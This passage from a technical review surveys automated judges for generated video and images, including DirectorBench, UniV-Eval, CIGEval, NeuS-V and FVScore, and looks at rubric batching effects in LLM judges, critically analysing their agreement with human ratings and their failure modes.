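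DirectorBench shows how to build a detailed diagnosis from separate checks, but its main text also has no single-pass baseline, so the results cannot show how much of the diagnosis required separate agents. GPT-5.4 might have found the same weaknesses in a single call if given the same frames, transcript and list of checkpoints.

### Scoring shot by shot

DirectorBench measures the cuts, but its checkpoints apply to the film as a whole. *UniVBench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge, UniV-Eval, that scores each shot separately in a fixed sequence of steps. PySceneDetect first cuts the video into shots. One agent then assigns each part of the request, and each reference image, to the shot it describes. A second agent compares every shot with its part of the request, using a 21-item checklist that includes subjects, actions, lighting and camera. A third agent turns the resulting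 list of weaknesses into scores.

Scoring by shot makes a fault easy to locate, but the result depends on how the first agent divides the request. Suppose the request mentions the red coat only once, at the beginning, and the agent assigns that sentence only to shot one. If the coat turns blue in shot nine, that shot still matches its own part of the request. The captions in UniVBench reduce this risk because they describe the scene again after each cut, but a user's request may not do this.

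Human experts reviewed a random 10% of the data, and UniV-Eval agreed with them nearly 85% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how good 85% is. The videos are also much simpler than a twenty-shot film, since half of the 200 have one shot and the others have 3.72 on average.

Wei and colleagues also show a case where a judge with a thorough checklist missed the main problem. In a video of someone slicing a cucumber, the judge flagged that the skin was too smooth and lacked the white dots in the reference image. A person noticed that the knife was cutting in a direction that could not have produced the slices on the board. The checklist has items for the subject and the action, but the fault was in how the action related to its result.

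### Choosing what to inspect next

*Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is more adaptive and judges a video or image generator rather than a single finished film. A user asks a question about the generator, and a planning agent chooses one aspect to test. Another agent writes a few prompts for that aspect, usually three to nine, and the generator produces new samples. A tool scores the samples or answers questions about them. The planning agent then either chooses the next aspect or stops and writes its conclusion.

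For the question "How precisely can the user specify object relationships?", the agent began with simple arrangements of two objects. After the generator did well on those, the agent tried scenes with three or more objects, and then unusual ones. The generator began to miss details, such as a leaf in a bird's beak or a ladder that should have reached the ground. A fixed test would include the same number of easy prompts however well the generator did on them.

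VBench, a standard test for video generators, uses an average of 290 videos to evaluate one quality, whereas the agent used 23 to 25. For one generator, this cut the evaluation time from 284 minutes to 24. To measure accuracy, Tian and colleagues divided the VBench scores into five tiers, from very low to very high. With GPT-4o as the planner, the agent chose the same tier as the full test 44.8% of the time and came within one tier 81.3% of the time. If all five tiers were equally common, an agent that always chose the middle tier, "moderate", would come within one tier 60% of the time, so the 81.3% is less impressive than it looks.

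They also trained a small open model, EA-3B, to do the planning. On generators that did not appear in its training data, it chose the right tier 31.1% of the time and came within one tier 64.9% of the time.

Using so few samples may leave the agent with too little evidence. When Tian and colleagues raised the budget to 30 prompts for two generators, on four qualities where the score is a percentage of successes, the share of answers within one tier rose by 15 points on average. These experiments compare the agent with the full benchmark but don't include a test on 25 prompts chosen at random, so we can't tell how much the agent gains from choosing its prompts well.

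A judge of one finished film can choose its next question in the same way, but it cannot request a new sample. It has to get further evidence from other parts of the film or from the files the generating system left behind.

### Reading the workflow as well as the film

Those files are the main addition in *VideoWeaver* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by several of the researchers behind UniVBench. In its test cases, an AI agent has to plan a long video, generate the clips and join them. The judge receives the final video, the intermediate files and the execution trace, which is the log of the steps the agent took. The judge runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's framework for agents, with DeepSeek V4 as the underlying model. In each round, it can call tools to inspect the logs, extract frames, separate the audio or transcribe speech.

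The judge scores six aspects of the process and seven aspects of the result. Most scores are 0 or 1, and each comes with evidence, a confidence level and written feedback. The judge can use the trace to answer questions it couldn't answer from the film alone. If a character looks wrong, for example, the judge may find in the trace that the agent never opened the user's reference image. However, reading the trace may also bias the judge's view of the film.

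Wei and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 cases. The table gives the share of identical answers and Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties.

| Question | Identical answers | Kendall's τ-b |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent merge its clips into one video? | 99.5% | 0.892 |
| Does the video have the right length and format? | 94.5% | 0.815 |
| Do characters and scenes stay consistent? | 67.8% | 0.563 |
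| Is the plot clear and logical? | 76.3% | 0.390 |

Agreement was high on every question that could be answered from a log or a file's properties. It was at least 91.7% on each of the five process questions in the comparison, and between 67.8% and 80.4% on the film's qualities other than format. The plot question had a higher rate of identical answers than the consistency question but a lower correlation, probably because most plots passed, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

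The lower figures may still be close to the best possible. All three annotators gave the same answer 67% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so two randomly chosen annotators agreed 78% of the time (0.67 + 0.33 × 1/3). That average includes the easy process questions, so annotators probably agreed less often about the film itself.

A high process score shows only that a step took place, so an agent that writes a poor plan still gets full marks for planning. The separate scores for the result can also mislead. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that produced 30 seconds of video for a 60-second request. The video failed on length but could score well on consistency, because it had fewer clips in which something could change. Wei and colleagues use human rankings for their final comparison of systems and the judge mainly for feedback to improve the agents.

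### How an early mistake affects every later step

When each step uses the previous step's results, an early mistake limits what the later steps can find. You and colleagues call this upstream lock-in. Suppose the shot detector misses the cut between shots four and five of the film about the red coat. The later steps then receive 19 units instead of 20. A system that matched units to shot descriptions by position would compare the last 15 units with the wrong descriptions, and it could report 15 faults in a film that has none. An agent that matches them by content, as UniV-Eval's should, may limit the error to the merged unit, but it still has to give one answer about the background and one about the camera angle for a unit that contains two shots.

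The content profile in DirectorBench can cause a different kind of error. In the film about the red coat, the only voice is the narrator's. If the profile records the narration as the girl's dialogue, the lip-sync check will apply, and the film will lose marks because her mouth doesn't move. A person might notice this in the report. It is harder to spot the opposite mistake, where the profile misses a character who does speak. The lip-sync check then never runs, and the weighted mean leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the score looks as complete as any other.

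Small error rates also add up. Suppose the segmentation, the matching of text to shots and the choice of checks are each right 95% of the time, and the final check is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects them, all four steps are right only about 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90).

DirectorBench lowers its confidence when tools fail or contradict one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A shot detector that runs normally but misses a cut gives no sign of failure, and the agents that rely on its shot list may all agree.

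An adaptive judge has a better chance of recovering. If it finds two different rooms in what should be a single shot, it can rerun the detector with a lower threshold. To do so, it needs access to the original film and must recognise the odd result as a segmentation error rather than a flaw in the film. Adaptive control also introduces new failures. Tian and colleagues report that their agent can choose an unsuitable tool, propose the same test again, stop too early or fail to stop. They require the agent to give a reason before each action and cap the number of rounds. These measures limit computation but do not ensure that the agent asks the right questions.

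Developers can at least trace these mistakes through the intermediate results. DirectorBench saves every tool call and its result, so a developer who doubts a low continuity score can look up the detected cuts and compare them with the film.

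## How is each criterion tied to an external signal?

A shot detector can help a judge check whether a film has the right number of shots, but not whether the narrator sounds sad. Either the developer must match each criterion with a relevant measurement in advance, or the judge must do so as it works. The table lists common pairings.

| Criterion | Signal | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
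| Number and length of shots | Cuts, which a shot detector finds from sudden changes between frames | Slow dissolves, and whether a cut makes sense in the story |
| Smoothness of a transition | Change in the mix of colours across the cut | A change between two different rooms with similar colours |
| Amount of movement | Optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames | Whether the girl or the camera moved, and what she is doing |
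| Wording of the dialogue | Transcript from a speech recogniser | Tone, emotion and most sounds other than speech |
| Lip-sync | Correlation between mouth movement and loudness | Whether the mouth forms the right words |
| Presence of an object | Boxes from an object detector | Whether this is the right person or dog, and what it is doing |
| What stands in front of what | Estimated depth of each object | Left and right, and real distances |
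| Spelling of a sign | Text recognition | Whether the sign belongs in the scene |
| Physically correct motion | Code applied to the tracked positions of objects | Whether the objects touched, and any movement of the camera |

Most of these signals measure only something close to the criterion. The colour and motion measures in DirectorBench (Chen et al.) will score a cut from a dark kitchen to a snowy street as abrupt even if the story calls for it, so an agent still has to interpret the numbers.

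Even a simple signal can measure the wrong thing. *VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates videos and checks them with tools. Its object detector marks a subject as found if the subject appears in even one sampled frame. That is enough to confirm that a dog appears, but not that it stays beside a girl. To check that, the agent can use the share of frames in which the detector found the dog, which the same tool also returns.

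Some systems choose the signals separately for each request. *VideoArgus* (2026) presents a judge that writes a rubric before it sees the videos, then gives each criterion its own plan for combining a vision-language model with visual tools. On all five tasks, covering 1,260 videos, the judge's rankings agreed with human rankings more closely than specialised evaluators' rankings did. In the paper's tool analysis, the tools added evidence that the model alone did not supply.

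### A motion check written in code

VideoGen-Agent's judge also includes a check based on a law of physics, which covers only collisions and falls and requires the prompt to give numbers, such as the mass and starting velocity of each object in a collision. The SAM 3 model outlines the objects and tracks them through the video. For a collision, the code estimates each object's velocity in the first and last half-second and multiplies it by the object's mass. The sum for both objects is their total momentum, which a collision should not change. The video passes if total momentum before and after the collision differs by at most 10%.

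Suppose a 0.3 kg ball moves right at 400 pixels per second towards a 3 kg cube at rest. The momentum before the collision is 0.3 × 400 = 120. If the ball bounces back at 200 pixels per second and the cube moves off at 60, the momentum afterwards is −60 + 180 = 120, and the video passes. If the cube moves off at 70 instead, the total is 150, which is 25% too high, and the video fails.

For a fall, the code estimates velocity from each pair of neighbouring frames and acceleration from the change in velocity. The acceleration must be non-zero and constant to within 10%. It doesn't have to match real gravity, because the code can't convert pixels into metres.

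Li and colleagues assume a fixed camera and acknowledge that perspective and changes in depth can distort the result. The check also doesn't establish that a collision took place. If the ball passes straight through the cube and neither changes velocity, momentum stays the same and the video passes. A realistic video can fail if friction slows the ball before the final half-second.

The code therefore has to be paired with a judge that can look for contact and rebound. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of physical realism makes up 70% of the physics score, the motion check 20% and visual quality 10%. On 100 pairs of physics videos, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 94% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report the agreement without the motion check, so it is unclear how much the check contributes.

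### CIGEval: tools for comparing images

Most criteria can't be reduced to a formula. To check whether an edited photograph contains the right pair of glasses, a judge has to look closely, and tools can help by showing it where to look. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a judge called CIGEval. It grades images generated from a prompt and, in most tasks, other inputs, such as a photograph to edit, a picture of an object to include or a line drawing to follow.

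CIGEval starts by choosing the relevant questions from a list of five:

- Does the image follow the prompt?
- Does the edit follow the instruction?
- Did the edit leave the background alone?
- Does the object match the one in the reference picture?
- Does the image follow the control input, such as the line drawing?

For each question, the judge model chooses among four tools. Grounding takes the name of an object and returns the coordinates of a box around it. Difference compares two images pixel by pixel and returns the places where they differ. Highlight darkens everything outside a chosen region to a quarter of its brightness. Scene Graph uses a multimodal model to produce a structured list of the objects in the image, their attributes and their relations.

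In one case, an editing system had to put a particular pair of glasses into a photograph. VIEScore, the judge by Ku and colleagues, gave the result a high score even when it ran on GPT-4o. CIGEval used Grounding to find the glasses in both pictures and Highlight to isolate them, and GPT-4o then detected that the shapes and designs differed. Another edit had to add water and flowers to a bathtub. VIEScore gave it 8 out of 10 for leaving the rest of the picture alone, but CIGEval gave it 2 because Scene Graph had listed a second, smaller tub that was not in the original.

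The judge scores each question from 0 to 10 and takes the lowest score as the final one. An edit that scores 9 for following the instruction, 8 for the background and 2 for the glasses gets a 2, because failing one condition spoils the image. VIEScore also uses the lowest score when it rates how well an image meets its conditions, so the aggregation rule probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the two judges.

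Wang and colleagues compared them on ImagenHub, a collection of 4,801 images from 29 models. Each image has three human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings for two backbones, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column shows the correlation between the human raters' scores.

| Task | VIEScore, GPT-4o | CIGEval, GPT-4o | VIEScore, 7B | CIGEval, 7B | Humans |
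|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate from text | 0.4989 | 0.5027 | 0.4218 | 0.4347 | 0.5044 |
| Edit a marked area | 0.5421 | 0.5465 | 0.3555 | 0.4685 | 0.5390 |
| Edit from text alone | 0.4062 | 0.4090 | 0.0252 | 0.2567 | 0.4230 |
| Follow a control image | 0.4972 | 0.5402 | 0.2836 | 0.3752 | 0.5443 |
| Generate a given subject | 0.4806 | 0.4930 | 0.4264 | 0.4374 | 0.4780 |
| Insert a given subject | 0.4800 | 0.5185 | −0.0452 | 0.4863 | 0.4887 |
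| Combine two subjects | 0.4516 | 0.4931 | 0.3328 | 0.3251 | 0.5927 |
| Reported average | 0.4459 | 0.4625 | 0.2516 | 0.3780 | 0.4700 |

With GPT-4o, CIGEval did better on every task, but the gain was under 0.005 on three of them. The gain was about 0.04 on following a control image, inserting a subject and combining two subjects, where the judge must check several conditions at once.

The gain was much larger with the 7B model. More than half of it came from the task of inserting a given subject, where VIEScore's ratings had almost no correlation with people's and CIGEval's had a correlation of 0.4863. Editing from text alone accounted for almost another quarter. Both tasks require the judge to compare two nearly identical pictures, and the smaller model apparently could not find the differences without help. Ku and colleagues had already found editing harder to judge than generation, even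 with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o also had less room to improve. VIEScore was 0.024 below the human average with GPT-4o and 0.218 below it with the 7B model. CIGEval closed 69% of the first gap and 58% of the second, so by this measure the tools look about equally useful for both backbones. The human average isn't a strict limit, however, since GPT-4o exceeded it on some tasks.

A third explanation, less favourable to the tools, is that some of the 7B judge's improvement came from a stronger model describing the picture. This would be the case if the judge used the default version of Scene Graph, which runs on GPT-4o. For the GPT-4o judge, that version is hardly an external signal, because the same model describes the picture and does the judging.

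Tools did not always help the weaker models. The 7B judge did slightly worse with CIGEval when evaluating images that combine two subjects. An older backbone, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, improved on average from 0.1432 to 0.2164 but fell from 0.1948 to 0.1420 on text-to-image generation, where there is no second picture to compare. A weak model can also choose the wrong tool or misread its output. Training can reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 2,274 examples of GPT-4o using the tools, selected for scores close to human ratings. The model's correlation on the held-out part of ImagenHub rose from 0.3455 to 0.4631.

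To see which tools mattered, they removed one at a time from the GPT-4o version:

| Version | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All tools | 0.7262 |
| Without Difference | 0.7020 |
| Without Scene Graph | 0.6471 |
| Without Grounding | 0.6376 |

The ablation used only 50 random images per task. For a single task of that size, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. Averaging over seven tasks narrows the interval, but the small loss from removing Difference could still be due to chance. The same judge averaged 0.4625 on the full benchmark, and random sampling doesn't easily explain the large gap between that and the average in the first row. The two averages may come from different calculations. The ablation gives some reason to think that Grounding and Scene Graph help, but little idea of how much.

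These backbones are old (the GPT-4o version dates from May 2024), and current models may notice the wrong glasses without a tool. The comparison is still useful because it keeps the backbone fixed, but it doesn't show how much the same tools would help a judge built on a current model.

### NeuS-V: strict logic for video

An image check needs one answer, while a video check may need an answer for every moment and a rule for combining the answers. Temporal logic, which engineers use to verify software and hardware, provides such rules. "Always" means a statement holds throughout, "Eventually" means it holds at least once, and "Until" means one statement holds up to the moment another becomes true.

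*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic to generated video. Its system, NeuS-V, uses a language model to turn the prompt into a logical formula. A small vision-language model then takes three frames at a time and outputs a confidence score for each basic statement, such as "the cyclist turns." NeuS-V uses these scores to build an automaton, a network of states in which each state is one combination of true and false statements. The probability of moving to a state is the product of the scores that match it. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

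The correlation between NeuS-V's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across four video generators. It was between 0.58 and 0.70 on prompts whose formulas had one temporal operator and between 0.27 and 0.44 on those with two. With three operators, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.78, probably because each group had so few prompts.

Because the method multiplies confidences across frames, it can give a correct clip a very low score. If the girl's coat is red in all 32 frames of a clip and the model is 95% confident in each, the product is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. With 64 frames it is about 0.04. The number of possible states also doubles with each new statement, from 32 for five statements to 1,024 for ten.

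NeuS-V reached a Pearson correlation of 0.263 when Do and colleagues tested it on FVBench, their set of prompts with several connected events. Doubling the number of frames cut the correlation to about 0.1. Most of NeuS-V's scores fell between 0 and 0.2, whatever people thought of the video.

### FVScore: from a prompt to a set of checks

FVScore, which Do and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the temporal operators but drops the automaton. It first lists propositions, which are small claims that a check can confirm or reject. Explicit propositions come from the prompt. Implicit propositions cover requirements the prompt leaves unstated, and most of these come from what happens in the video.

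Many of the implicit propositions concern physical common sense, for example that a box keeps its size, that it doesn't move before something pushes it, or that a falling ball reaches the ground. Others require each character to keep the same identity and each sound to match what is on screen. One standard proposition forbids abrupt scene cuts. This suits a continuous clip, but the film about the red coat would break the rule at each of its 19 cuts, so a developer would have to rewrite the proposition before using FVScore on a film of many shots.

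Each proposition has a temporal operator and a route, and the route determines how FVScore checks it. On the neural route, a model examines keyframes or short stretches of video. On the graph route, Gemini 3 Flash first describes each keyframe in a fixed vocabulary, such as "door: open" or "door: closed", and a program then searches these descriptions. Specialised tools handle a few narrower questions. SAM 3 and a depth model determine which objects are in front of others, a classifier identifies close-ups and wide shots, and Nvidia's Sortformer identifies who is speaking.

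Three annotators reviewed the propositions for 150 videos and judged 96–97% of the explicit ones and 83–89% of the implicit ones faithful to the prompt or video. Three other annotators reviewed 120 routing choices and approved every choice of the depth and shot-size tools, but only 80–94% of the choices for motion and audio.

Most of FVScore's evidence still comes from Gemini. Do and colleagues tried several motion estimators but dropped them because they measured pixel movement and missed real actions when the camera moved, an object blocked the view or the image blurred. VideoGen-Agent can use tracked motion because it checks only for collisions and falls, whereas FVScore has to recognise any action a prompt might mention.

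### One proposition, step by step

Suppose a prompt asks for a guard who taps a badge to open a door. One proposition is that the door stays closed until the guard taps the badge. FVScore collects a confidence score for each part of this proposition at each keyframe, and these scores form a confidence trace.

| Time | Door is closed | Guard taps badge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 s | 0.95 | 0.05 |
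| 2 s | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 s | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 s | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The tap comes at four seconds, but the door is already open at three. FVScore's version of Until takes the lowest confidence that the door is closed before the tap, which is 0.20, so the proposition gets a low score. If the door had stayed closed, with a confidence of 0.85 at three seconds, the score would be 0.85. Strict multiplication of the confidences would give that correct video 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69, and each extra frame would lower the score further.

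Always takes the average confidence and Eventually takes the highest. "The guard taps the badge" needs Eventually, which gives 0.90. Always would give 0.22 because a tap lasts only a moment. But if a developer used Always to check that the door was closed before the tap, the first four values would average 0.75, which would almost hide the early opening. Do and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can give too little weight to a brief but serious failure.

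A single bad frame can also change the result under the softer operators. Averaging protects Always from this, but Until still depends on the lowest value. If motion blur leaves the model with low confidence that the door is closed at one second, a correct video fails. Eventually has the opposite weakness, because a single false detection is enough for an incorrect video to pass.

### Dropping violations that people would not notice

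Without calibration, FVScore tends to score videos lower than people do, because it may find flaws that no viewer would mind, such as a missing shadow or a slight change in a box's shape. Its last main step, perception-aware calibration, therefore uses a language model to judge whether people would notice if the video broke each proposition. The prompt includes up to 20 violations from videos that people rated highly, which count as negligible, and up to 20 from videos they rated poorly, which count as important. FVScore drops the negligible propositions and averages the rest.

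Calibration can lower a score as well as raise it. Suppose four physical propositions score 0.2 for the box keeping its size, 0.3 for the arm touching the box before it moves, 0.1 for the box's shadow and 0.9 for the number of boxes. The average is 0.375. If calibration drops the shadow, the average rises to 0.47. If it also drops the number of boxes as trivial, the average falls to 0.25.

The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on FVBench. The third column shows the best result Do and colleagues got from any method other than FVScore and the self-consistency judge.

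| Criterion | Self-consistency judge | Best other method | FVScore, uncalibrated | FVScore, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Consistency over time | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.364 | 0.441 |
| Physical common sense | 0.240 | 0.303 | 0.326 | 0.558 |
| Match of sound and picture | −0.110 | 0.247 | 0.657 | 0.678 |

The largest improvement is on sound. FVScore lists each sound with its start and end times, then checks the matching stretch of silent video for something that could have made it. A plain judge has to find the sounds, locate them in time and compare them with the picture all at once. The next-best method on this criterion, a specialised metric called PEAVS, was trained mainly to detect faults such as delayed or muted audio. FVBench also requires the right event to cause the sound, which PEAVS doesn't measure.

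On physical common sense, FVScore has almost no lead until calibration, which adds 0.232. About nine tenths of its final advantage therefore comes from learning which faults people care about. Most of the competing methods had no human ratings to learn from, so the comparison is not quite fair to them. Giving a plain judge the same ratings would show how much of the gain depends on having separate propositions to filter.

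FVBench also favours FVScore, because Do and colleagues wrote its prompts from the temporal-logic patterns that FVScore's operators can express. FVScore's lead is smaller on the public test sets. On EvalCrafter, calibrated FVScore beat the best alternative by only 0.034 on matching the prompt and lost to it on consistency, 0.578 to 0.594.

Results also depend on the backbone. Without calibration, FVScore's correlation for matching the prompt was 0.550 with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.434 with Qwen3.8-Omni and 0.271 with Qwen3.5-27B. The last figure is below the 0.360 that Gemini achieved as a plain judge.

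### What happens when parts of FVScore change

Do and colleagues then changed one component at a time, leaving calibration out. The table shows how well each version matched human ratings of prompt-following on FVBench and the single-event clips of VideoFeedback.

| Version | FVBench | VideoFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.550 | 0.558 |
| Neural route only | 0.441 | 0.503 |
| Graph route only | 0.085 | 0.329 |
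| Strict temporal logic | 0.091 | 0.368 |
| Always for every proposition | 0.183 | 0.535 |
| Twice as many frames | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Four times as many frames | 0.277 | 0.580 |

Strict logic reduces the correlation to nearly zero on FVBench and makes it slightly negative on physical common sense. Using Always for everything lowers the correlation almost as much on FVBench but only a little on VideoFeedback, presumably because order and timing matter less when a clip contains only one event.

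The graph route fails when used alone because the program treats anything missing from the scene description as false. If Gemini's description omits the badge, no search can find it. Yet adding the graph route to the neural one raises the correlation from 0.441 to 0.550, so the graph is useful for the propositions suited to it. The experiment supports the choice of operators and routes, but it can't show how much the depth model or the speaker detector adds, because none of these versions removes only the specialised tools.

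Using four times as many frames halved the correlation on FVBench. Do and colleagues found that some of the extra frames were blurred, so detectors briefly lost an object and FVScore counted this as a violation. The Until operator may make the problem worse, because each extra frame could reduce the lowest value. On VideoFeedback, the extra frames slightly improved the result. Extra frames can therefore help a single-pass judge, but a judge that applies strict conditions to every frame also needs each frame to be readable.

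### When a signal is worth using

A signal is worth adding when it measures the criterion, the tool is right often enough, and people care about the faults it finds. PEAVS and the discarded motion estimators did not meet the first condition. GenEval, a widely used test for image generators, meets the first but shows how the tool's accuracy can be a problem. It uses an object detector and CLIP to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, so its signals match its criteria.

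However, *DynEval* (2026) reports that the detector often misses plainly visible objects. *Echo-4o* (2025) notes that it can also reject a correct picture of a "green hotdog" because hotdogs are rarely green. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method that helps image generators follow complex prompts. GenEval marked 227 of the resulting images as failures, but GPT-5.5 rechecked them and judged that 190 (84%) met the requirements.

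GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, and it rechecked only the failures, so this isn't an estimate of the detector's overall error rate. Better generators may be part of the problem. Suppose a detector catches every bad image but also rejects 10% of good ones. If 500 of 1,000 images are bad, it rejects 550, and 50 of those rejections are wrong. If a better generator produces only 30 bad images of 1,000, the same detector rejects 127, and most of those rejections (97) are wrong.

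A detector can still beat a judge model on a criterion suited to detection. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests whether image generators obey prompts that say what to leave out, which depends largely on whether certain objects are present. On 600 human-labelled images, its detector-based evaluator wrongly rejected fewer acceptable images than any of the judge models. It took 0.78 seconds per image and needed only one pass, however many objects the prompt named.

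Whether people care about a fault depends on the scene. Do and colleagues point out that viewers may overlook a missing shadow in a fast action sequence but notice it at once in a close-up. Their calibration step uses text without the video, so it can miss this difference.

Whether calibration is useful also depends on what the video is for. It is useful for predicting viewers' ratings, but it can remove faults from the assessment that matter for other reasons. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a simulated driving video in which a truck has to move into the car's lane within two seconds. A viewer might not notice if the truck took two and a half seconds, but an engineer testing the car's planning system would need to know.

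## Should a judge rule on criteria together or one at a time?

FVScore checks each proposition separately, while DirectorBench gives each agent a group of criteria to rate. A developer faces the same choice even when the judge has no tools. Suppose the film about the red coat has a rubric of 40 yes-or-no criteria, which the judge can answer in one call or in 40 separate ones. If the film, the frames, the wording and the judge model stay the same, any systematic difference between the verdicts comes from the other criteria in the prompt and what the model has already written about them.

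### Why other criteria might affect a verdict

Ideally the verdict on a criterion r would be the same whichever rubric R it appears in:

v(film, {r}) = v(film, R)

A common argument for asking a judge about one criterion at a time is the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to separate qualities. A rater who loves a film's photography may also score its sound generously. Psychologists have described the effect in human raters since 1920. Separate calls can only partly prevent it, because the judge still sees the photography when it grades the sound, even if it hasn't just written praise of the photography.

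Criteria can also interfere with each other directly. If the judge has just written that the coat changes colour, it may be stricter about the next criterion, on the girl's face. A criterion's position in the list may matter too, since the last verdict follows 39 others. In a batched call, the judge also has to find evidence for all 40 criteria in one reading, which is harder when the evidence is scattered.

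Judging criteria together may also have advantages. A judge given overlapping criteria at once can avoid penalising the same error twice, such as a coat that is wrongly blue. The other criteria may help clarify a vague one.

### How often verdicts change

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) directly tests this condition on four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers kept each answer the same and varied the criteria. They compared judging criteria alone with judging them together, compared small sets with larger ones, shuffled the order, and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

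On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or one at a time, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. These figures are consistent, since nine criteria that each had an 88.7% chance of keeping their verdict independently would all keep it about 34% of the time. Repeating an identical call changed at most 2% of verdicts, so randomness explains little of the difference between the two modes.

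The difference between scoring criteria together and one at a time sometimes grows with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific answers scored on a five-point scale, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores for a criterion rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, the same model's agreement between modes fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 88.4%. The order of the criteria also affected scores. When the researchers shuffled the ResearchQA criteria, Qwen3-14B left all its scores unchanged for only 26% of answers.

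One example shows how the total score can stay the same despite these changes. The task was to fill in a missing term about business ethics, and the answer was plausible but had no citation. When Qwen3-14B judged each criterion alone, it gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. When it judged them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4, so the total was 10 both times.

In ten ResearchQA samples, the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text. As Qwen3-14B generated its analysis of the second criterion, about 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first. This is consistent with earlier analyses influencing later ones, but ten samples can't establish that the attention caused the verdicts to change.

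A changed verdict may be better or worse. The paper's closest thing to an accuracy test is agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, which favours neither mode. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when judging criteria separately (80.1% against 79.5%, and 83.0% against 81.5%). Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed more often when judging them together (77.3% against 72.9%, and 72.6% against 70.2%).

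The paper proposes keeping the single call but training the judge to reason about each criterion as it would if it saw that criterion alone. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of ResearchQA answers that received identical scores whether criteria were judged together or separately from 22% to 59%. But the training did not make the model's batched verdicts more accurate on HealthBench, where their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

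### RuVerBench: long reports and longer coding logs

Human labels allow a better test of accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases, each with an AI system's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. Research reports account for 1,615 cases, and the other 843 concern coding trajectories, which are records of a coding agent's messages and tool calls.

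Two groups of annotators labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81). The researchers then rechecked the evidence to settle the disagreements. They tested 18 judge models with one criterion per call. The scores below are balanced accuracy, so random guessing scores 50.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
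| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Better human group | 95.4 | 94.8 |

The best judges nearly match the human average on both kinds of material. On coding, however, that average combines two groups that scored 94.8 and 86.2, and GPT-5.4 scores well below the better group. The human scores are also somewhat inflated because the final labels came from the same two groups, so any mistake both groups made became the final label and was scored as correct.

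Peng and colleagues then tested batched calls with six of the judges on a fixed 20% of the cases. On reports, the effect was mostly small. Changes ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5, with 13 of the 18 under three points. Performance generally declined, except for Qwen3.5-27B, which gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points at every batch size. The losses did not grow steadily with batch size, as most judges did worse with three criteria per call than with four.

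The losses were much larger on coding trajectories. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy for four of the judges, compared with one criterion per call.

| Criteria per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −1.9 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| Three | −11.5 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| Four | −15.7 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| Five | −25.8 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

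Nine of these sixteen losses are 20 points or more. One of the other two judges gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call, but all six lost points with four or five. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to having to make several decisions over a long log, where the evidence is scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs.

The result clearly favours separate calls, but the size of the effect is less certain. The sample is a fifth of the 843 cases, or about 169. If it has the same share of unmet criteria as the full set, it contains only about 29 of them. Balanced accuracy gives those 29 cases half of the total weight, so a judge that approved everything would score 50, and one that wrongly approved 12 more of the 29 would lose about 20 points.

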